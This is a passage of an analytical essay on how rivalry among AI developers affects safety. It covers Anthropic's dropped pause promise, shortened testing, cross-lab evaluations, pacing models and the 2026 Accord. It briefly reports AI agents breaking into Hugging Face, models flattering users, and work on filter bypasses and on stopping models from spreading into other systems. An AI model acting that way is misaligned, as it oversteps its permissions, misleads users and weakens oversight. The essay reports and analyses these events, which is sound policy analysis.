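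Uncertain tests and impossible safeguards would trouble even a company with no rivals, but it could wait until the tests improved and the security existed. Anthropic's reason for not waiting was competitive. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

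Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this situation had "not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for it. It therefore changed its promise in anticipation of being left behind by less careful rivals. Few documents show competitive anxiety altering a written safety commitment so directly. The fear is partly about safety, though, because the harm Anthropic said would come from losing is that less careful companies would control a dangerous technology.

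The promise to delay when ahead also suggests that Anthropic wants more than to win, since a company that wanted only to win would not offer to give up some of its lead for safety. But Anthropic gives up little by making this offer while its lead is small, and it decides for itself whether it has a lead.

The old policy also had a problem that had little to do with rivals' conduct. Crossing a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund accept this point. They criticised the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because they think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honour.

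They still object to Anthropic dropping its old promise. Breaking it would have attracted heavy public criticism, so without it Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are too high. A real pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have moved governments or rivals to act. On this view, Anthropic gave up one of the few things that could have helped solve the collective problem it complained about. Williams and Freund add that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Anthropic had moved in that direction by September, when it was reportedly seeking federal oversight of the standards body it planned with OpenAI and Google.

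Others objected to the change of promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that the change broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, blamed the industry for its predicament. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

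The change affected promises more than existing practice. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and committed to maintaining them whatever its rivals did. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals it had set for itself. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its filters.

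Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding comparable reports. This would resemble the effect in the experiment, where one player's move made the next player's easier. It would also be hard to distinguish from imitation, since many companies had already modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### Less time for testing

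A company can do less of what its written policy describes without changing the policy. In July 2024, for example, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for danger, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, and its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

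OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Greater efficiency could explain some of the reduction, since an automated test can run in hours what would take a person weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor doesn't need every test repeated. But automating tests and skipping repeats doesn't help much with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. That takes people trying things for a long time, as the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests.

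These accounts are closer to direct evidence of motive than a policy document is, because people inside the process named competition as the reason. But the sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about safety are more likely to be dissatisfied. The cuts to testing were also not permanent. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor. Competitive pressure seems to have shortened testing when nothing had visibly gone wrong, but an accident then outweighed that pressure for a time.

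### What rushing did to the quality of structural biology

The reports about OpenAI do not show that shorter testing made its models more dangerous, because nobody has a measure of model safety reliable enough to compare rushed and unhurried releases. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, does have a reliable measure of research quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used it in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) to study how competition to publish first affects that quality.

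Structural biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the position of atoms. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, so Hill and Stein could see how long each team worked on its structure. The first team to publish a structure receives most of the credit. A team that spends another month improving its result risks being beaten to publication, much as an AI developer that spends another month testing risks being beaten to release.

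Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein before anyone had worked out its structure to estimate how important it was likely to seem. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and they rushed the work, finishing sooner but producing lower-quality structures.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which would also lower the quality of the results. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are funded to study large numbers of proteins and have less to gain from publishing first. In these groups, the link between a protein's importance and poor quality was much weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong. Scientists in these groups may differ from other biologists in other ways, so the comparison is strong evidence but not proof.

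The study is more relevant to AI companies than the experiment, because it follows professionals doing their own work with their careers at stake and compares people under more and less competitive pressure. It still concerns ordinary quality, not danger. A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time until somebody improves it, and the scientists who published it may lose little. A frontier developer whose model fails badly can lose customers or face lawsuits, which gives it more reason to take care. But other scientists can inspect a protein structure in the archive, while outsiders see little of a company's testing, so a developer can spend less time on tests with less chance that anyone will notice.

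### The Pentagon dispute

A company may also refuse to let its models be used in ways it considers dangerous. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, Axios reported in March.

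OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Its critics said the agreement was broad enough to allow many military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. If they are right, OpenAI accepted terms close to those Anthropic had refused, and Anthropic's refusal changed which company supplied the models more than it changed what the government could do with them.

Anthropic had this substitution in mind when it dropped its promise to pause. Yet within days of arguing that restraint achieves little if others carry on, it refused a powerful customer that could turn to a rival, and did so at its own expense. It may have believed that some uses are wrong even if a rival would permit them. The refusal also risked less than a long pause would have, because it endangered one important customer rather than the technical lead on which all of Anthropic's customers depended.

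Unlike the government's response, the public's did not hurt Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app download chart in the days after the dispute. Anthropic's revenue kept growing that year, although nobody can say how much the dispute contributed. In September the company signed the White House Accord alongside OpenAI, so the dispute had not shut it out of the administration's plans for AI. OpenAI gained a foothold in classified work but drew criticism about surveillance.

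The dispute resurfaced that autumn in an argument over Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed reasons to doubt the company, among them the February policy change, its enormous purchases of computing power, and a comment after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including the clash with the Defense Department, its strict filters on biology, and its refusal to sell to Chinese-based companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

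Both lists can be accurate, because a company that believes it has to be at the front to make AI safe will spend a good deal on safety and resist anything that threatens its position. The comment about second place expresses that belief almost exactly.

Anthropic's behaviour late in the year also fits this description. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safeguards. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

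Those are real delays for a company whose shares had been trading for less than two weeks. But in the same post Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own wait was between a sixth and a quarter as long. He argued that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and added that Anthropic might lengthen its own. A company that feared its rivals as well as the technology would have more reason to start so far below its own recommendation, since it might choose a wait it could bear even if no rival did the same.

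## When rivalry raises safety standards

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful developer can make competition improve safety, which they call a "race to the top". Amodei argues that a company that stays competitive, sometimes leads, and still manages its risks will move the rest of the industry towards its practices.

Rivalry can raise safety standards only if customers, job applicants or governments can tell which developer is safer and care enough to favour it. Rivals then have to respond by becoming safer themselves rather than cutting prices or advertising more. They also have to keep the new practice once it becomes a burden.

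The invented example of companies A and B shows how large the reward for testing has to be. Suppose customers who notice that one company tests less than the other move x units of profit to the more careful company. If B tests fully, A earns 4 by testing and 5 − x by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns x − 1 by testing and 0 by cutting corners. A earns more by testing in both cases if x is more than 1, so customers can have the same effect as a fine. But if customers notice only some of the time, the reward has to be larger. With a reward of 4 units, they would have to notice more than a quarter of the time.

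In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave two examples of Anthropic's approach. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so the delay did not prevent a race, and customers could hardly reward Anthropic for withholding a product they didn't know about. Anthropic was also the first developer to adopt a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which rivals could copy because it was public.

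The strategy may also speed up the race. *Two Anthropics* points out that Anthropic can raise its rivals' safety standards only by staying competitive at building the technology it calls dangerous. Other developers then have one more competitor to fear, so the industry could release models with better safeguards but release them sooner. The essay adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue. That claim is less convincing, since companies often copy successful competitors.

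### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic dates its first policy to 19 September 2023. Amodei presented it six weeks later at the Bletchley summit (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). The last row of the table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety.

| First framework | Developer | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
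| September 2023 | Anthropic | Before the Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (trial version) | Three months after Anthropic, with no deadline |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Four days before the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | The month of the Paris summit, the deadline set at Seoul |
| None by June 2026 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Mistral and Z.ai had promised one at Seoul |

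OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of copying, because it came soon after Anthropic's and no agreement required it. But Anthropic credited an outside group, now called METR, with originating the approach in its first policy, and the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so OpenAI could have been responding to METR or the government instead. *Two Anthropics* similarly argues that the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may resemble Anthropic's because all three companies faced similar pressures.

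Google DeepMind published its framework so close to the Seoul summit that the company was probably preparing for the commitments. The deadline explains even better why the February 2025 group published when they did. If those companies had mainly wanted to match Anthropic, they could have done so at any time in the previous 17 months.

Anthropic may still have influenced other companies through governments. The Seoul text called for every signatory to define the level at which a model's risks become intolerable, which is the basic design of Anthropic's policy. That would be a success for Anthropic, but it came about because governments asked all the companies for the same thing, not because customers punished those without a framework.

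Even the deadline had limited effect, since Mistral and Z.ai missed it. More recent changes also have legal causes. California has required large frontier developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the EU code requires signatories to write one. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

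The frameworks also weakened under pressure, and companies that watch one another closely can copy looser rules as easily as stricter ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Competitor clauses had already spread from Anthropic to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, and all of them reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

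Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the system of voluntary pledges has begun to weaken before governments have established a lasting alternative.

### Rankings and public criticism

A published ranking could make safety more visible to people who will never read a framework. For its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protections. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4 is an A, 3 a B, 2 a C and 1 a D.

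| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's apparent fall may mean little, because the institute gives it a C+ for the same score in its text. Even without OpenAI, three companies fell and only Meta rose. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades.

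The longer trend is better for the leading companies. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C, and Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) all received a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which relays an IEEE Spectrum article. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore moved closer to Anthropic, as we would expect in a race to the top, but xAI and Z.ai have not.

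It is harder to show that the ranking caused any of this. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but it was also preparing for new laws. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey, which suggests that a low grade puts little pressure on some companies.

The grades also reward what companies show to outsiders. Converted back into points, the three leaders' grades average 2.9 for sharing information but 1.2 for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other six companies average about 1 and 0, respectively. The reviewers may have set a harder standard for existential safety, but a company competing for reputation would also put more effort into work that others can see. There has been little sign of progress on existential safety, and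 Fortune (2025) reported that the winter edition also gave only Ds and Fs in that area.

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. It also can't verify what companies report. It left out spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it, so a developer could double that spending without improving its grade.

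Researchers at rival companies have the expertise to judge some safety work that the public can't. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous skill at AI research. In July 2025 Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published one the next month. By then the EU's rules for general-purpose AI had also taken effect, so the criticism may not have been the only reason. Researchers have an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but other specialists can check a specific complaint about a test.

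Rivalry and rankings cannot fix weak safety tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An outsider comparing two developers' results may therefore misjudge which developer is safer.

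### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their own models so that the tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in Anthropic's simulated tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

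OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to bypass their safeguards. In a test of whether models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using them in about 6% of conversations. However, the exercise produced findings that a company would not choose to advertise, including Anthropic's conclusion that a rival's model often did better than Claude.

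It is less clear that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it launched only weeks after the tests. Bowman and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was much better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and somewhat less prone to flattery. Both companies might have made these improvements anyway. The exercise more clearly improved testing, since Anthropic used it to improve its own tools and OpenAI saw its models in situations it had not thought to try.

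The companies did not make joint testing routine. Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising, and suggested that publishing test materials would reach more developers. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still hoped to repeat the tests.

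In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a binding contract under which each could test the other's commercial models but not keep the data, and said talks were continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary of the coverage.

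Of Ehsan's two explanations, legal liability fits better. If a rival warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. A company can avoid creating that evidence by refusing to let rivals test its models, unless a law makes every developer accept such tests. Ehsan also suggests that a tester could learn a rival's weaknesses or use its answers to train a cheaper copy. That would be a serious obstacle for unreleased models, but the proposed deal covered models already on sale.

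Companies may accept testing by a neutral evaluator more readily than testing by a rival. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the White House Accord also committed it to independent assessments.

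### Nuclear plants that lose money when they shut down

The American nuclear industry offers better data on whether commercial pressure harms safety. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. According to Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

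An idle reactor costs its owner nearly as much as a running one, because fuel is a small part of the cost and the owner still has to pay staff and lenders. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day, so an unplanned ten-day shutdown costs almost $10 million in lost sales. A regulated utility lost less from a shutdown, because it could often recover its approved costs from customers even when a plant stood idle.

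Maintaining a reactor well enough to keep it running avoids these losses and also makes it safer. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, explain that most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

The published version of Hausman's study, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared changes in safety at nuclear plants that utilities sold with those at other plants. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold plants also generated more electricity. Her summary for LSE (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at these plants, and less worker exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

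Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their objections in *Comment*. They dispute whether safety improved, but neither study found that the sales made it worse.

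The new owners were under pressure to cut costs, but they weren't racing to invent a more powerful reactor before a rival did. Federal inspectors also continued to supervise every plant, so the study doesn't show what owners would have done without regulation. It also can't show how the change of ownership affected the risk of a meltdown, because none occurred. An owner's interest in keeping a plant running protects the public from a meltdown only to the extent that the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents meltdowns.

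### Which safety work gains from rivalry

An AI developer has a similar reason to build agents that don't break down or ignore instructions, since customers notice these failures and can leave. The table shows how the conditions for a race to the top apply to different kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | Can outsiders see it? | Cost to the developer | Who suffers if it is missing | Likely effect of rivalry |
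|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making agents obey instructions and report honestly | Yes, in ordinary use | Partly repaid in sales | Mostly customers | Improves it |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Small | Nobody directly | Spreads it, but rivals may also copy weaker terms |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Very little | Large | The developer and the public | Improves it as far as the developer's own losses justify |
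| Searching for rare dangers before release | Very little | Delays the launch | Mostly the public | Erodes it |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Only if the developer announces it | Very large | Mostly the public | Discourages it, unless a release would bring lawsuits or lost customers |

The Index offers some support for the lower rows. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm. Such trials take time and money, and few customers would know to ask for them. OpenAI disclosed that it completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, when no customer could yet have noticed a problem.

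Customers have sometimes rewarded a company for taking a stand on safety, as when Claude rose in the download charts after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They were responding to a refusal that had been in the news for days, and a month of extra testing rarely gets that much attention, even when it prevents more harm.

Governments can make it profitable for developers to do safety work that buyers can't see. Ehsan expects banks, hospitals and public agencies to buy externally tested models once a regulator requires it, which would give developers a commercial reason to pass the tests. But buyers mainly pay for protection against their own losses, so a bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

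## Whether rivals can slow down together

Competition does little to encourage pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up), because customers do not reward a company for leaving a model unbuilt. But every developer has a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin them all, and that may be enough for rivals to slow down together without a government forcing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when it would be enough.

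### When pacing pays

In the model, two companies can each develop AI at any speed from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a company's capability does at full speed. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability passes the threshold, but once one does, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. Stopping development doesn't end the danger immediately, because an AI system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

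The competition has no endpoint or final prize. A company's profit rises as its own capability grows and falls by less when its rival's capability grows by the same amount. Two companies that advance together therefore both earn more, but either would earn still more by getting ahead.

The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two amounts of profit growth. The smaller is what both companies would gain by racing instead of advancing at the speed of the safety threshold. The larger is what one company would lose by slowing to that speed while its rival raced.

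| Danger of racing | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below the smaller amount | Only racing | Either company would gain by breaking away from joint pacing |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but neither gains by slowing against a rival that always races |
| Above the larger amount | Only pacing | Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does |

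The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is between them at 0.9. If the companies start level at the threshold and both pace, then under the paper's formulas each one's future profits are worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit, after discounting for delay and the chance of disaster. If both race, the figure is 0.345. But a company that is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival draws level gets only 0.340 if the rival never slows, so it would rather race, even though both would be better off pacing.

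Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Two racing companies could switch to pacing without changing their values or their estimate of the danger if each came to believe the other would slow down too. A rival's public promise could therefore matter a great deal here. If the danger is below the lower limit, the promise would change nothing, because racing would still be the better choice.

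Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the form that Fudenberg and Koh study, the company behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it. A developer that thinks it must stay ahead to keep AI safe would find that hard to accept.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater and companies are more patient. Faster safety research helps mainly because companies that keep pace with the threshold can then advance faster, so they give up less by not racing. Racing is still possible, however close safety progress comes to full development speed.

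The model assumes two companies that agree on where the safety threshold lies. In 2026, the United States and China each had several frontier developers, and there was no accepted measure of when an AI model becomes too capable for the available safeguards. A company could believe it was still below the threshold while its rivals thought it was cheating. On the other hand, the model also assumes that companies care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would slow down in more situations.

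### What rivals can see

Developers often have stronger models in their laboratories than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that has promised to slow down can then race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices and speeds up, the company has built a lead that the rival can't erase.

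If the danger is above the upper limit, pacing lasts with any delay in discovering cheating, and if it is below the lower limit, pacing fails with any delay. Between the limits, the outcome depends on the length of the delay. In the same example, with a danger of 0.9 at every distance above the threshold, secret racing is worth 0.345 under the paper's formula if the rival notices at once, 0.38 if it takes 0.3 units of time, and 0.41 if it takes a whole unit. Honest pacing is worth 0.40, so it lasts only if rivals discover cheating within about 0.6 units. The unit has no fixed real-world length, so we can't convert that limit into months.

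Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators track it. In an older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because companies use the information differently in each model.

| Assumption | Armstrong and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
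|---|---|---|
| When companies choose | Once, at the start | Continuously |
| What being ahead brings | The only chance at a single prize | Higher profits for as long as the lead lasts |
| What they do with the information | Work out how much safety they can cut and still win | Notice a rival speeding up, and respond |
| Effect of openness | Teams take more risk than if nobody knew anything | Pacing is easier to sustain |

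Companies can change their plans from month to month, as several did in 2026, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. Armstrong's assumptions would fit better if developers came to believe they were in a final sprint for a decisive advantage. An evaluator could partly accommodate both theories by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without disclosing how capable its unreleased models were.

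### Promises with a penalty

Seeing a rival break a promise helps only if the breach has consequences. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, everyone races again after a breach, which also hurts the company that kept its word. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied a narrower penalty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using the short two-developer race from Han's earlier work.

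In this version, two developers can promise each other to be safe before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows the violator down. A developer that imposes the penalty itself may also lose some speed, so some developers are tempted to make promises and leave the punishing to others unless an institution does it.

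A developer that never promised to be safe faces no penalty for taking risks. This is an advantage when the danger is low, since the losses from a general safety rule would then outweigh its benefits. When the danger is higher, refusing to promise brings little advantage, because most of the simulated developers that are willing to promise safety also take risks if their rival refuses. Han and colleagues find that promises backed by penalties lead to good outcomes for the developers at every level of risk in the short race.

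Each of these agreements is between two parties, so they don't show what happens when most of an industry signs and a few strong competitors stay out. But they suggest that a test of the 2026 agreements is whether a company loses anything by breaking one.

### From the June offer to the September essay

In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's policy arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote in an essay that the company would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's reason for not going first, which is that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". He also mentions a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures,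 but no laboratory paused.

The employees' letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for less. Its signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Signatures had risen from about 1,200 to 1,386 by mid-September. Altman said on a podcast after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, Axios reported.

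Amodei made a fuller proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors and that the break-in had shown what could go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

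1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step would be the first to constrain developers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a model with a specified dangerous capability might have to pass specified tests before its developer could continue. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It also wanted to be sure that China would not overtake the United States, so Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with one for tighter controls on chips.

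Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

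Musk soon narrowed his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a released model. It would also lengthen the delay between building and releasing AI models, which makes joint pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

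Mark Zuckerberg had dissented more openly by opposing a standards body with federal oversight, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. The second step therefore lacked the support of one major developer. Trump and the Chinese state press also rejected a slowdown, so the third step had neither government's support.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text had not been released that day, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that it raised questions about enforcement. The controls and audits that Mascellino and others describe resemble the first of Amodei's steps. The reports mention neither his second step, a limit on the speed of development, nor a penalty for breaking the Accord. Gan estimates that more safety work without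 a limit on speed would leave most of the danger in place.

Implementation began slowly. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that runs until about 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and control of AI models, but not on the pace of development.

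On 3 December officials and the signatories set the deadlines for outside auditors and minimum standards. According to CNA, they also agreed that by the end of the month the companies would form an internal safety team and announce plans to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that the plans should cover biological as well as cyber risks and include a timetable, and that the companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Two signatories, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX (listed earlier as xAI), were not among the Forum's six members in its last annual report.

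The table shows how far the promises had come by early December.

| Promise | Companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Begun in October, with Anthropic able to require redactions |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI | Four assessors since November, with narrower access |
| Internal safety team and outside auditor | All six signatories | Due by 31 December |
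| Plan and timetable for technical controls | All six signatories | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for those controls | All six signatories | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Review by an independent board committee | All six signatories | Companies "will aim" to hold it by 31 January 2027 |
| Joint limit on the speed of development | None | No agreement reported |

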